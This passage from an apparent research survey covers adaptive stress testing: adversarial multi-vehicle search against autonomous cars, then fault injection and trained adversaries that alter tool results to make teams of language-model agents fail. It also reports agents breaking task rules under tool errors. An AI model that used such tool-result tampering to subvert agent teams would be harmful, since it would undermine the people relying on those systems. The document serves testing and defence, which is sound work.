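A search that steers several vehicles can make them work together against the tested car. One objection is that this can create coincidences that independent drivers would almost never produce. *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) states that "real traffic actors are not inherently adversarial". Another objection is that a crash the tested car could not avoid reveals nothing about it. Wachi (2019), in *Failure-Scenario Maker for Rule-Based Agent using Multi-agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, writes that a car will surely fail if several others try to hit it, and that such failures are useless for improving its software.

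### Three ordinary manoeuvres in the same second

In an invented example, the tested car drives in the middle lane of a highway, with one vehicle ahead and one on each side. The vehicle ahead brakes sharply while the other two start moving into the middle lane. Suppose each of these three drivers independently makes such a manoeuvre about once every five minutes, which is a probability of 1/300 in any given second.

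| Vehicles that must act in the same second | Average time until it happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes |
| 2 | 25 hours |
| 3 | 7,500 hours |
| 5 | 675 million hours |

These times include only driving in this formation. A driver who spends 100 hours a year in it would encounter the three-vehicle coincidence once every 75 years, but a fleet of 10,000 such cars would encounter it about 133 times a year. The same fleet would encounter the five-vehicle version once every 675 years. The objection is therefore much stronger against five colluding vehicles than against three.

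AST's log-probability term already penalises such coincidences. Each manoeuvre lowers the score by log 300, or 5.7 points, so a failure that needs one of them scores higher than a failure that needs three. Many methods that steer several vehicles have no such penalty.

A tester should ask separately how probable a failure is, whether the tested car could have avoided it, and whether it recurs when the other drivers act independently. Being hit from behind at a red light is fairly common and involves no collusion, but the waiting car can't prevent it. The three-vehicle squeeze is rare, but it still points to a fault worth repairing if the tested car could have dropped back as its neighbours drew level. Probability and recurrence also differ, because one exact sequence of movements can be extremely improbable even when many similar ones end in the same crash.

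### Adversaries with goals of their own

Wachi gives each adversary a personal reward as well as a reward for making the tested car fail. In the driving tests, an adversary earns its personal reward by keeping to the middle of the road and arriving quickly. The tested car fails if it has an accident or arrives very late. The table shows the results for two adversaries in 1,000 runs.

| Training of the adversaries | Tested car fails | Adversaries fail |
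|---|---|---|
| Personal reward only | 5.2% | 3.0% and 2.0% |
| Reward for the tested car's failure only | 100% | 98.1% and 98.2% |
| Both rewards | 6.9% | 2.5% and 2.9% |
| Both rewards, full method | 84.5% | 3.2% and 3.4% |

The full method also reruns each failure with fewer adversaries and rewards only the adversaries that contributed to it. It stores failed and successful runs separately so that training includes enough failures. In a simpler two-dimensional world, three adversaries trained this way made the tested agent fail in 99.2% of runs, while each adversary failed in at most 1.4%.

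It is less clear how much each part of the method helps. With only one adversary, no other adversary could have contributed to a failure, yet adding the step that identifies contributors raised the failure rate in the driving test from 42.3% to 65.6%. Chance differences between training runs may explain some of the increase.

Wachi uses the adversaries' own failure rate as the measure of natural behaviour. The low rates show that the adversaries no longer ram the tested car, but two drivers can box in a third without touching anyone. The personal reward doesn't penalise coincidences either. The adversaries act on their own observations, but during training a network that receives every agent's observations and policy evaluates their choices. They can therefore learn to work together without exchanging messages.

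### Rules and limits on aggression

In Wachi's method, a large enough reward for a crash can outweigh the personal reward. Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues prevent this in *Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents* (2019) by ranking the rules that adversaries must follow. An adversary that breaks a rule always gets a lower reward than one that breaks none, and breaking a more important rule lowers the reward more. The reward depends on how badly the tested car violates its own safety requirement only if the adversary follows every rule.

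The framework allows any number of adversaries, but each highway test uses only one. In the first test, the adversary drives ahead of a car with adaptive cruise control and must stay between a minimum speed and the speed limit. It caused collisions in about 55% of runs. In the second, the adversary merges into the tested car's lane and must be a safe distance ahead when it merges. It caused collisions in 76% of 371 training runs.

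These rules still allow rare behaviour. The minimum speed in the first test is close to zero, for example, so the adversary can slow almost to a standstill on a highway.

Qin and colleagues also tested whether an adversary in a pursuit game could be reused on larger grids. An adversary trained on a four-by-four grid caught its opponent from 68% of starting positions on that grid, 70% on a five-by-five grid, and only 9% on a ten-by-ten grid. A strategy that works from many starting positions doesn't depend on one exact coincidence, but a skilled pursuer may catch even an opponent that has no particular fault.

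In *Aggressiveness-regulated Multi-agent Stress Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2023 master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, Zhou trains several attackers together and limits how aggressive they can be. Zhou concludes that this takes more computation than training a single attacker but finds more complex accidents. In *Adversarial Black-Box Testing of Self-Driving Vehicle Algorithms with Reinforcement Learning*, a thesis from the same laboratory, Nahorna (2024) explains that attackers receive a penalty if the situation becomes too unrealistic or if they hit each other. The most successful algorithm in Zhou's highway tests was multi-agent constrained policy optimisation, which seeks the highest reward while keeping the average penalty below a limit. Single runs can still exceed that limit.

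The original target car had so few collisions that Zhou added two versions with built-in weaknesses. These are useful for checking that a search finds known faults, but they make the attackers look more successful than they would be against a well-built car.

Nahorna extended the tests to exits, merges, junctions and U-turns, and found news reports of real crashes that resembled the simulated ones. A matching report shows that this kind of crash has happened, but not how often, or whether the drivers behaved similarly beforehand. The scoring may also reward pile-ups. An attacker gains 10 points for hitting the target and loses 5 for hitting another attacker, so if the two scores are simply added, hitting both still earns 5 points.

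In *Red-Team Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Braking Scenario* (2025), several vehicles must obey safety rules while disrupting the tested car. *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity* (2025) uses a single vehicle whose aggressiveness the tester can set. The tester could raise the setting gradually and report the lowest level at which the tested car fails. This would be more informative than reporting a failure at full aggression.

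The adversaries in *KG-ASG* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) are designed to collude. One vehicle causes the collision, and up to two others narrow the tested car's escape space without hitting it. The attack succeeded in 92.6% of scenes in which the tested car replayed its recorded path and so could not react. No scene had a collision with more than one vehicle, so it is clear which vehicle caused each crash. But vehicles that block escape routes can create traps that no car could get out of.

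### Blame and a way out

Corso and colleagues use a reward that counts only collisions in which the tested car broke the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. If everyone followed these rules, no collisions would occur. The rules set a minimum safe distance between road users. With the study's settings, a car travelling at 11 m/s needs a gap of about 9 metres to a stationary obstacle ahead. If the gap becomes shorter, the car must brake at 0.7 g, and it isn't to blame for a collision if it does.

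A blame rule should therefore exclude most traps, because a car that responds properly is not at fault no matter how many vehicles surround it. But Corso and colleagues tested the rule with only one pedestrian. In their test with two cars and two pedestrians, they rewarded variety instead, so it doesn't show how well the rule works against several adversaries.

A car that is not to blame for a collision may still have been able to avoid it. In one simulation, a pedestrian walks into the side of a passing car. Under the rules, the car is not at fault because it didn't move sideways, but it might have avoided the collision by stopping earlier.

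Other methods check directly whether the tested car could escape. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety with Collision Scenario Integration* (2025) simulates a set of possible paths for the car and discards the scene if all of them end in a collision. *RiskStage* (2026) also requires the escape path to avoid the surrounding traffic. This matters when several vehicles attack, because the car may hit one while swerving away from another.

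*Teach-to-Crash* (2026) uses a simpler test. It counts a collision as avoidable if, at any checked moment in the last two seconds, the car had at least 5 metres of free space to one side or more clear road ahead than

v²/(2 × 6.5) + 1.5 metres,

where v is its speed in metres per second. At 20 m/s, this is about 32 metres. The paper describes the result as weak evidence of a correctable fault. One problem is that a car hit from behind on an empty road would pass the test, although braking would only have made matters worse.

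An escape path can also depend on knowing the attack in advance. For example, if a computer knows that a vehicle will cut in after three seconds, it can make the tested car brake after one. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prevent this by letting the response depend on the attacker only once the attack has begun. They first plan the attack against a car that doesn't react, then fix the attacker's path and look for a response. If they planned both together, the attacker could chase the responding car, or the car's safety goal could move the attacker's path away from the car so that no attack happens.

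Zeng and colleagues use one adversary per scene. A tester could apply the same procedure to several adversaries by fixing all their paths before looking for an escape. Finding one would show that the tested car could have avoided those particular movements, but not that it could have escaped the adversaries, because trained adversaries would have reacted to its new path.

### Behaviour learned from recorded traffic

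The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* describes the central challenge as finding situations that expose failures but could still occur. To keep the situations plausible, many methods rely on models trained on recorded traffic. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (2021) samples 20 possible futures for each recorded scene from such a model. It uses a scene only if, in at least one of these futures, the tested car moves and another vehicle that is not behind it comes within 10 metres.

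*LLM-attacker* (2025) uses a learned traffic forecaster to choose paths for several attackers. The forecaster proposes paths for each vehicle with their probabilities, and the method picks paths likely to cause a collision. The method assumes that the vehicles' future movements are independent, so each path can be plausible on its own, but the forecaster does not directly measure how often real drivers would take all of them at once.

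Some methods make the other vehicles help the attacker. In *Safety-Critical Traffic Simulation with Adversarial Transfer of Driving Intentions* (2025), one vehicle drives aggressively, and the others react to traffic but tend to cooperate with the aggressor. Liu and colleagues use a learned model to pick the background vehicles with the most influence on the tested car and the main attacker. They then alter these vehicles' paths in small steps within feasible limits, but the resulting paths can still be very unusual.

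*SaFeR* (2026) is stricter and limits the attacking vehicle to moves that are likely under its traffic model. It scored better than every method it was compared with on both its realism measures.

A common way to measure realism is to compare the distributions of speed and acceleration in generated and recorded traffic, as *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) does. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures the difference between the distributions and is zero if they are identical. But it cannot detect when events have been made to coincide. If a tester takes three sharp braking manoeuvres from different hours of recorded traffic and makes them happen in the same second, the speed and acceleration values don't change, so the divergence stays at zero.

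A measure of joint realism would have to count how often agents make rare manoeuvres at the same time. In the highway example, if two particular neighbours act independently, both should make a sharp manoeuvre in about 11 of every million seconds. If recordings show this happening in 40 of every million seconds, real drivers do it 3.6 times as often as they would if they acted independently. The tester could calculate the same ratio for the generated scenes. A ratio of 1,000 would show that the adversaries coordinate far more than real drivers do.

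### The case for joint search

A coordinated group of drivers could do anything that independent drivers do. So if no coordinated attack within certain limits can make the tested car fail, independent drivers within the same limits can't either. Joint search thus looks for an upper limit on the car's vulnerability, although a search that finds no attack may have missed one.

This limit can be far above the ordinary risk. In Wachi's tests, the car failed in 84.5% of runs against two trained adversaries but in only 5.2% when the other drivers followed their personal rewards.

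Real drivers also act together without planning to, because they react to the same events. Suppose a lost tyre appears on the highway once in 100,000 seconds, and each of the three drivers in the example then makes the dangerous manoeuvre with probability 1/2. All three do so once in 800,000 seconds, or about 220 hours, instead of once in 7,500 hours. A search that treated the three manoeuvres in the squeeze as independent would greatly underestimate the danger.

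Sometimes the coordination is deliberate. Insurance fraudsters stage crashes in which one car brakes in front of the victim while another blocks the next lane. Attackers may also send false position signals to drones, as in the tests by Yao and colleagues. In these cases, it doesn't matter how rare the behaviour is in ordinary traffic. The tester needs to know how many vehicles or signals an attacker could control, and should let the adversary control the same number.

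### Replaying failures with independent drivers

A tester could check whether a failure depends on collusion by replaying it with ordinary driver models in place of some of the adversaries. These drivers should share no goal but still react to the same events, such as a tyre on the road. The table shows the chance of a failure in a replay of the critical second from the highway example. One column assumes that the tested car fails only if all three vehicles act, and the other assumes that it fails whenever the vehicle ahead brakes sharply.

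| Adversaries' manoeuvres kept | Failure needs all three | Failure needs only the braking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 27 million | 1 in 300 |
| Braking | 1 in 90,000 | certain |
| Braking and one lane change | 1 in 300 | certain |
| All three | certain | certain |

The original search could return the same crash in both cases, but the replays show that only one case depends on a coincidence. A few thousand runs per row are enough to distinguish the two cases, but not to measure a rate as low as 1 in 27 million.

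Two studies have done parts of this check. In one, Wachi reruns the simulation after each failure to find how many adversaries the failure needs, first with one adversary at a time, then with pairs of those that could not cause it alone. But the vehicles kept in each rerun are still trained adversaries, and the others are removed instead of driving normally. The number of reruns also grows quickly with the number of adversaries.

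In *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) search only over where one additional vehicle starts and where it is heading. Ordinary driving policies then control every vehicle, so none drives adversarially and any collision occurs without collusion during the run. They count a collision as the tested car's fault if the car is moving faster than 0.5 m/s when its front hits something.

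| Starting scenes | Any collision | Tested car at fault | Less than 3 seconds from a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | 1.34% | 0.15% | 1.26% |
| Vehicle placed close by, with a similar destination | 9.07% | 0.87% | 1.10% |
| Chosen by the trained search | 4.20% | 0.97% | 5.64% |

On average across 12 combinations of driving policies, placing a vehicle close to the tested car causes the most collisions, but the tested car is at fault in only about a tenth of them, compared with almost a quarter with the trained search. However, the dangerous starting scenes are specific to one combination of policies, and Wu and colleagues report that the search doesn't transfer to policies it hasn't trained with.

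The failures may also depend on an unlikely starting scene instead of unlikely driver behaviour. Initial speeds and distances to the destination differed from recorded traffic much more in scenes from the trained search than in scenes from the untrained generator. Wu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the requirement that the tested car travel more than 25 metres. A tester who replays a joint failure with independent drivers would also have to estimate how often real traffic produces the failure's starting positions.

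## Teams of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a large language model connected to software that lets it use tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Agents in a team divide a task and send each other instructions and results as text. A search for failures in such a team works by disturbing messages and tool results instead of the movements of cars or aircraft.

### One language model driving a car

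So far, AST has mainly tested language models one at a time. For example, *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* (Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues, 2025) applies it to models that drive a car on a simulated highway. The simulator describes the surrounding traffic in words, and the model outputs one of five actions, such as changing lanes or slowing down.

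The search freezes the simulation at one moment and uses MCTS to change the model's prompt step by step. It has nine possible changes:

- ask for a conservative or an aggressive driving style (two changes);
- leave out all positions, speeds, accelerations or lanes (four changes);
- leave out the examples of earlier decisions;
- add random noise to the measurements;
- shuffle the order of the details.

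Every prompt specifies one of the two driving styles and includes at least one kind of measurement, so there are 2 × 15 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 240 different prompts.

The model answers each prompt five times. The reward is the increase in a score for how bad the five answers are. One version uses entropy to measure disagreement among the answers, which is 0 if all five are the same, about 0.42 if they split three to two, and 1 if all five differ. Another uses the simulator's own reward for the chosen actions, with the sign reversed so that crashes score highly. Neither version includes a probability, so the search looks for the most harmful prompt instead of the most probable harmful one. Chakraborty and colleagues note that a tester could account for probability by adding a penalty for removing sensors that seldom fail.

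The table gives the share of prompts whose five answers included at least three different actions, averaged over 20 traffic situations. The search used the entropy score.

| Model | Search of all 240 prompts | Search of about 60 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 61% | 61% |
| Dolphin 3.0, 8 billion parameters | 53% | 51% |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion parameters | 24% | 27% |

Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that a partial search is enough to characterise a model. The similarity of the two columns is less encouraging for a failure search, because 60 random prompts would have given about the same shares. With only 100 iterations, the search probably spent most of them trying each change for the first time.

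The other cars on the highway are ordinary simulated vehicles. Chakraborty and colleagues leave it to future work to steer these cars over several steps, so the study tests one model at one moment.

### Adaptive searches on whole teams

Three searches from 2026 test whole teams, but none looks for the most probable failure. *FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 open-source applications that each use a team of agents. The software reads an application's source code to work out what each agent should do and in which orders the agents may speak. A test keeps the user's task but can switch one agent to a different model, change how random its answers are, or change the order of the agents. If a test triggers a new behaviour or speaking order, the search uses that test's starting point and kind of change more often.

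FLARE found 61 failures specific to teams. In one video-making team, the director agent was supposed to end the work when the video was finished. The settings forbade any agent from speaking twice in a row, which prevented the director from ending the work, and the team kept repeating its steps. Three general testing tools found only two to six crashes. The best of them covered 87.4% of the speaking orders, not far below FLARE's 96.9%, so FLARE probably found more failures mostly because it recognises those that do not crash the program.

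*Evo-Attacker* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an AST adversary. It uses reinforcement learning to train a language model that can alter at most three of one agent's tool results per run. The model receives a reward when the team fails its task. The table shows the team's scores in a "flat" structure.

| Task | No attack | Most harmful of four earlier methods | Trained adversary |
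|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (MultiAgentBench) | 66.2 | 48.8 | 39.2 |
| Coding (HumanEval) | 67.5 | 46.3 | 38.6 |
| Research (MultiAgentBench) | 80.0 | 61.4 | 54.6 |
| Web tasks (WebArena) | 33.3 | 19.6 | 14.5 |

The limit of three replaces a disturbance model and shrinks the search. If ten agents send 30 messages each, there are about 4.5 million ways to choose up to three of the 300 messages, compared with 2 × 10^90 ways to choose any number of them. However, the limit does not distinguish common errors from absurd ones.

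The third search, in *Black-Box Red-Teaming of Multi-Agent Systems via Reinforcement Learning* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), looks for security weaknesses. *ProbeLLM* (2026) applies tree search to language models, but only to find questions that a single model answers wrongly.

### Disturbances and their probabilities

*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that inserts faults into messages between agents, model calls and tool calls, and records matching runs with and without the fault.

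The disturbances can be ordinary. Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, gave single agents travel-planning tasks with tools that sometimes returned a service error, a partial result or a slightly misformatted one. The agents then broke more of the rules for the trip. Extending the task to more than 50 steps had the same effect.

If only one agent acts at a time, the search chooses a disturbance for that agent rather than a joint disturbance for the whole team. If it can choose one of five kinds of fault or no fault, each node in the search tree has six branches, compared with 6^10, or about 60 million, when ten agents act at once. A run of 300 messages still has 6^300 possible paths. If several agents act at once, the record of who reads whose messages could define the edges of a coordination graph.

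A tester can estimate the probability of a tool error by counting such errors in logs, and network statistics are a poor substitute for these counts. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) inserted network faults into 3,600 runs and found no visible effect on the agents' messages in 36% of them. A fixed delay made the message late in 58.3% of cases and caused a timeout in the rest. Damaged data packets never led to an agent accepting a damaged message, presumably because the network detected the damage and sent the packets again. The tester therefore has to measure the rate of garbled messages directly instead of inferring it from the rate of damaged packets.

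Changes to the wording are harder to score. Chakraborty and colleagues describe an AST method by Hardy and colleagues (2025) that trains a language model to write prompts that provoke toxic replies. The method needs the probabilities that a model assigns to each token, or piece of a word. These probabilities measure how ordinary the wording is, but not how often an agent makes a particular copying error. For example, "pay 400 dollars" and "pay 900 dollars" are about equally ordinary, even if an agent rarely copies one as the other.

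Longer messages also have lower probabilities. If each token lowers the log-probability by 2 on average, a message of 100 tokens lowers it by 200, while a tool error that occurs once in 1,000 calls lowers it by only 6.9. A search that simply added up these numbers would almost always choose tool errors. The tester could instead use measured frequencies for each kind of fault, and use token probabilities only to choose between wordings of the same fault.

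*When Stress Becomes Signal* (2026) tests five team structures by sampling text disturbances from a known distribution, but it does not search for the worst cases.

As with crowds, a disturbance model must include shared causes. If all ten agents depend on one hosting service, a single outage causes errors in all of them at once.

### Failures and near failures

Whether a team of agents has failed can depend on how failure is defined, which makes it less clear-cut than whether two aircraft have come within 500 feet of each other. Zhou and colleagues counted one run as a failure even though its final answer was correct, because three pieces of evidence that the task also required had gone missing along the way.

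If a language model judges the runs, the search also finds the judge's mistakes. Suppose a team fails in 0.1% of runs, and the judge wrongly reports a failure in 1% of the successful ones. Then about ten out of eleven reported failures are false. Hui and colleagues have a second model check the first one's reports, which helps only if the two don't make the same mistakes.

Teams also fail without any disturbance. In the HumanEval test by Yan and colleagues, 32.5% of solutions were wrong before the attack. If a search counted every failure, a harmless disturbance would appear to cause one in about a third of its runs. The tester needs several runs with the disturbance and several without it, because one successful run without it is not enough. If every task had the same failure rate, a success without the disturbance followed by a failure with it would happen by chance in 22% of pairs of runs.

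Another problem is finding a miss distance. Yan and colleagues reward only the final result and compare eight runs of the same task, so a disturbance that rarely causes a failure usually does not guide the search. Partial measures could help, such as the share of software tests that the team's program passes or the number of required facts that reach the last agent. Disagreement between repeated answers is less reliable, because entropy is zero whenever a model gives the same answer five times, whether that answer is safe or dangerous.

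### Replaying a conversation

Lee and colleagues' method returns to an earlier situation by replaying random seeds. This works for a team only if the seeds also determine every word the models write. Testers may be able to ensure this on their own computers, but a hosted model can give different answers to the same request. The service may not let users set a seed, the company may update the model, and small numerical differences can change a word. If each of 300 calls repeats its earlier answer with probability 0.99, the whole conversation repeats only 5% of the time.

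Recording the answers avoids this problem. Chakraborty and colleagues store the five answers to each prompt and reuse them whenever the search returns to it. With a team, the tester could load the first 199 messages from the recording, change message 200 and call the models only from there. If the changes are spread evenly over the conversation, this saves about half the calls. The tester also has to restore any files and databases the agents have altered.

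A recording of one failure doesn't show how often the same disturbance would cause it again. The search should therefore rank each disturbance by its own probability multiplied by the probability that a failure follows, as the criticality score does for drivers' manoeuvres.

### The price of 1,000 iterations

A search with ten agents, 30 turns per agent and 1,000 iterations makes 300,000 model calls. Chakraborty and colleagues estimated that 24,000 calls to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would cost $95 in September 2025. The table extends this estimate at the same rates, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The last row assumes that each call's input includes all earlier messages in the conversation.

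| Calls | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24,000, one driving model | 9 million | 4.5 million | $95 |
| 300,000 of the same length | 113 million | 56 million | $1,190 |
| 300,000 with the full conversation | 8.5 billion | 56 million | $26,400 |

Prices for later models differ, but the ratio between the last two rows depends mainly on how much each agent reads. A team whose agents read only the messages addressed to them would cost far less to test. Lower prices for text that a model has already processed would also reduce the cost.

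Chakraborty and colleagues advise against substituting a cheaper model for the real one during the search, because each model they tested drove differently. Another way to save is to concentrate the runs on serious failures. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) gives these failures more weight, whereas the usual AST reward ignores severity.

### Three team structures under the same faults

The largest of these fault experiments, by Zhou and colleagues, covers 100 tasks such as shopping on a website, repairing software and doing office work. They built each team in three ways:

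- In the sequential team, a planner instructs a worker, whose evidence goes to a verifier and then to an agent that makes the final decision.
- In the hierarchical team, a supervisor instructs the worker and checks the evidence itself.
- The flat team is the sequential one with an extra line that carries the worker's evidence directly to the final agent.

Across 15,882 faults and three models, the flat team completed 53.0% of its tasks, the sequential team 3.3% and the hierarchical team 3.2%. These averages depend heavily on which faults the researchers chose, because five of the six kinds of fault in the main experiment affect the message that carries the finished evidence, the only message the flat team has a second copy of.

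The next table breaks down the effects by which message was lost. It covers website administration tasks that the team, using the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, completed when no message was lost.

| Lost message | Sequential | Hierarchical | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction or tool request | 90.7% | 94.6% | 87.0% |
| Tool result | 72.2% | 62.5% | 75.9% |
| Finished evidence | 0% | 0% | 94.4% |

The flat structure has a clear advantage only in the last row. After losing a tool result, the worker obtained another in 82 of 110 runs by the sequential and hierarchical teams, and 74 of those 82 runs succeeded. The other 28 all failed. In the forum, software and office tasks, the worker could not obtain another result, and no team recovered from a lost request or tool result.

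Yan and colleagues' results fit this pattern, although their teams differ in design. One of the earlier attack methods, which alters tool results, lowered the score on the first coding task by 17.4 points in a flat team and 15.5 in a chain. The error enters before the agents share their results, so adding connections between them only spreads it.

The most harmful fault varied with the task. In flat teams, altered content caused a failure in 99.6% of shopping runs but only 3.1% of software runs. Missing content caused a failure in 53.0% of shopping runs and in all software runs. A fixed list with only one of these faults would make one kind of task look much safer than it is, which is a reason to search over several kinds of fault.

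An incomplete message may be harder to notice than a lost one. Zhou and colleagues call a failure silent if the team carries on without an immediate sign of trouble. Among failures with complete records, 76.2% of those caused by partly missing content were silent, compared with none of those caused by lost evidence messages. *AgentCheck* (2026) reports a similar contrast for five single agents, which passed an average of 9.2 out of 10 tests when a tool failed to run properly but only 4.8 when it returned bad data. To help testers trace such faults, *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) provides 275 recorded runs from five teams, with ten known kinds of fault.

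Other experiments make one or more of the agents faulty. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) finds that teams of language models tolerate faulty agents better than teams of traditional software agents do, across several network structures. Its proposed method gives more weight to messages from confident agents, which could make the team less reliable if a faulty agent is confident.

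### Copies that make the same mistake

Many teams use the same model for every role. Like aircraft that fly the same policy, these agents may all fail for the same reason. Suppose three copies vote on an answer and each is wrong in 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in 2.8% of cases. If all three are wrong on the same questions, the majority is also wrong in 10% of cases, so voting is no more accurate than using one copy.

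The driving tests provide some indirect evidence about teams of agents, because five answers from one model amount to answers from five copies reading the same text. Chakraborty and colleagues found prompts on which the five answers largely agreed, but the preferred action changed with the wording or with which measurements were missing. If such a change leads to a bad action, a vote among the copies will select that action.

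Using different models doesn't help if they all receive the same wrong information. When Zhou and colleagues changed the model, the team recovered from only between 0.2% and 4.5% of its failures, compared with between 19.3% and 27.0% when they switched to the flat structure. The flat team succeeded in none of 18 runs when the same corruption reached both lines. Resending the evidence repeated the error, but fetching the evidence again from the original source could correct it.

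Neither study measures how often copies in a team are wrong together. A tester could give two copies the same disturbed message in many tasks, count how often both are wrong, and compare that count with the one expected if their errors were independent.

### Rerunning the worst case

The highest failure rate measured in a search is usually an overestimate. Suppose a tester tries 1,000 disturbances, runs each one ten times, and every disturbance causes a failure in 5% of runs. There is a 64% chance that at least one of them produces four or more failures in its ten runs. The search would then report a failure rate of at least 40% for a disturbance whose true rate is 5%.

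In *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) show the same effect when choosing the best result instead of the worst. They compared three ways of organising an agent's work on 40 tasks, with two runs per task. The best one beat the standard method by 3.75 percentage points, or three runs out of 80. On 40 new tasks, the advantage was zero. This removes the reason for preferring one method, though 40 tasks are too few to show that the two are equally good.

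A search that concentrates on the kinds of test that fail often also distorts the overall failure rate. Suppose one kind of test fails in 2% of runs and another in 40%. The overall rate is 21% if each kind gets half the runs, but 36% if the second kind gets 90% of them. *CART* (2026) compares an adaptive search with replays of its fixed starting cases and finds that the increase in failures differs greatly between models. These rates measure how much a search can uncover rather than how often the models fail in ordinary use.

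The remedy is to confirm a finding with data that were not used to discover it. Xu and colleagues choose the comparison and the rule for weighting the tasks before they see any results from the second set. A stress tester would likewise settle on the disturbance and the definition of failure, then run the team again with new random choices. Running the team equally often without the disturbance shows how many of the failures would have happened anyway. With 100 runs of each kind, this takes 60,000 model calls, a fifth of the budget for the search.

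Rerunning the same task shows whether a failure recurs on that task, but not whether it affects others. *ProbeAgent* (2026) tests this by creating new tasks that keep the suspected cause and change the rest, then running the same agent on them. If the agent makes the same mistake, the cause is probably not specific to the original task.
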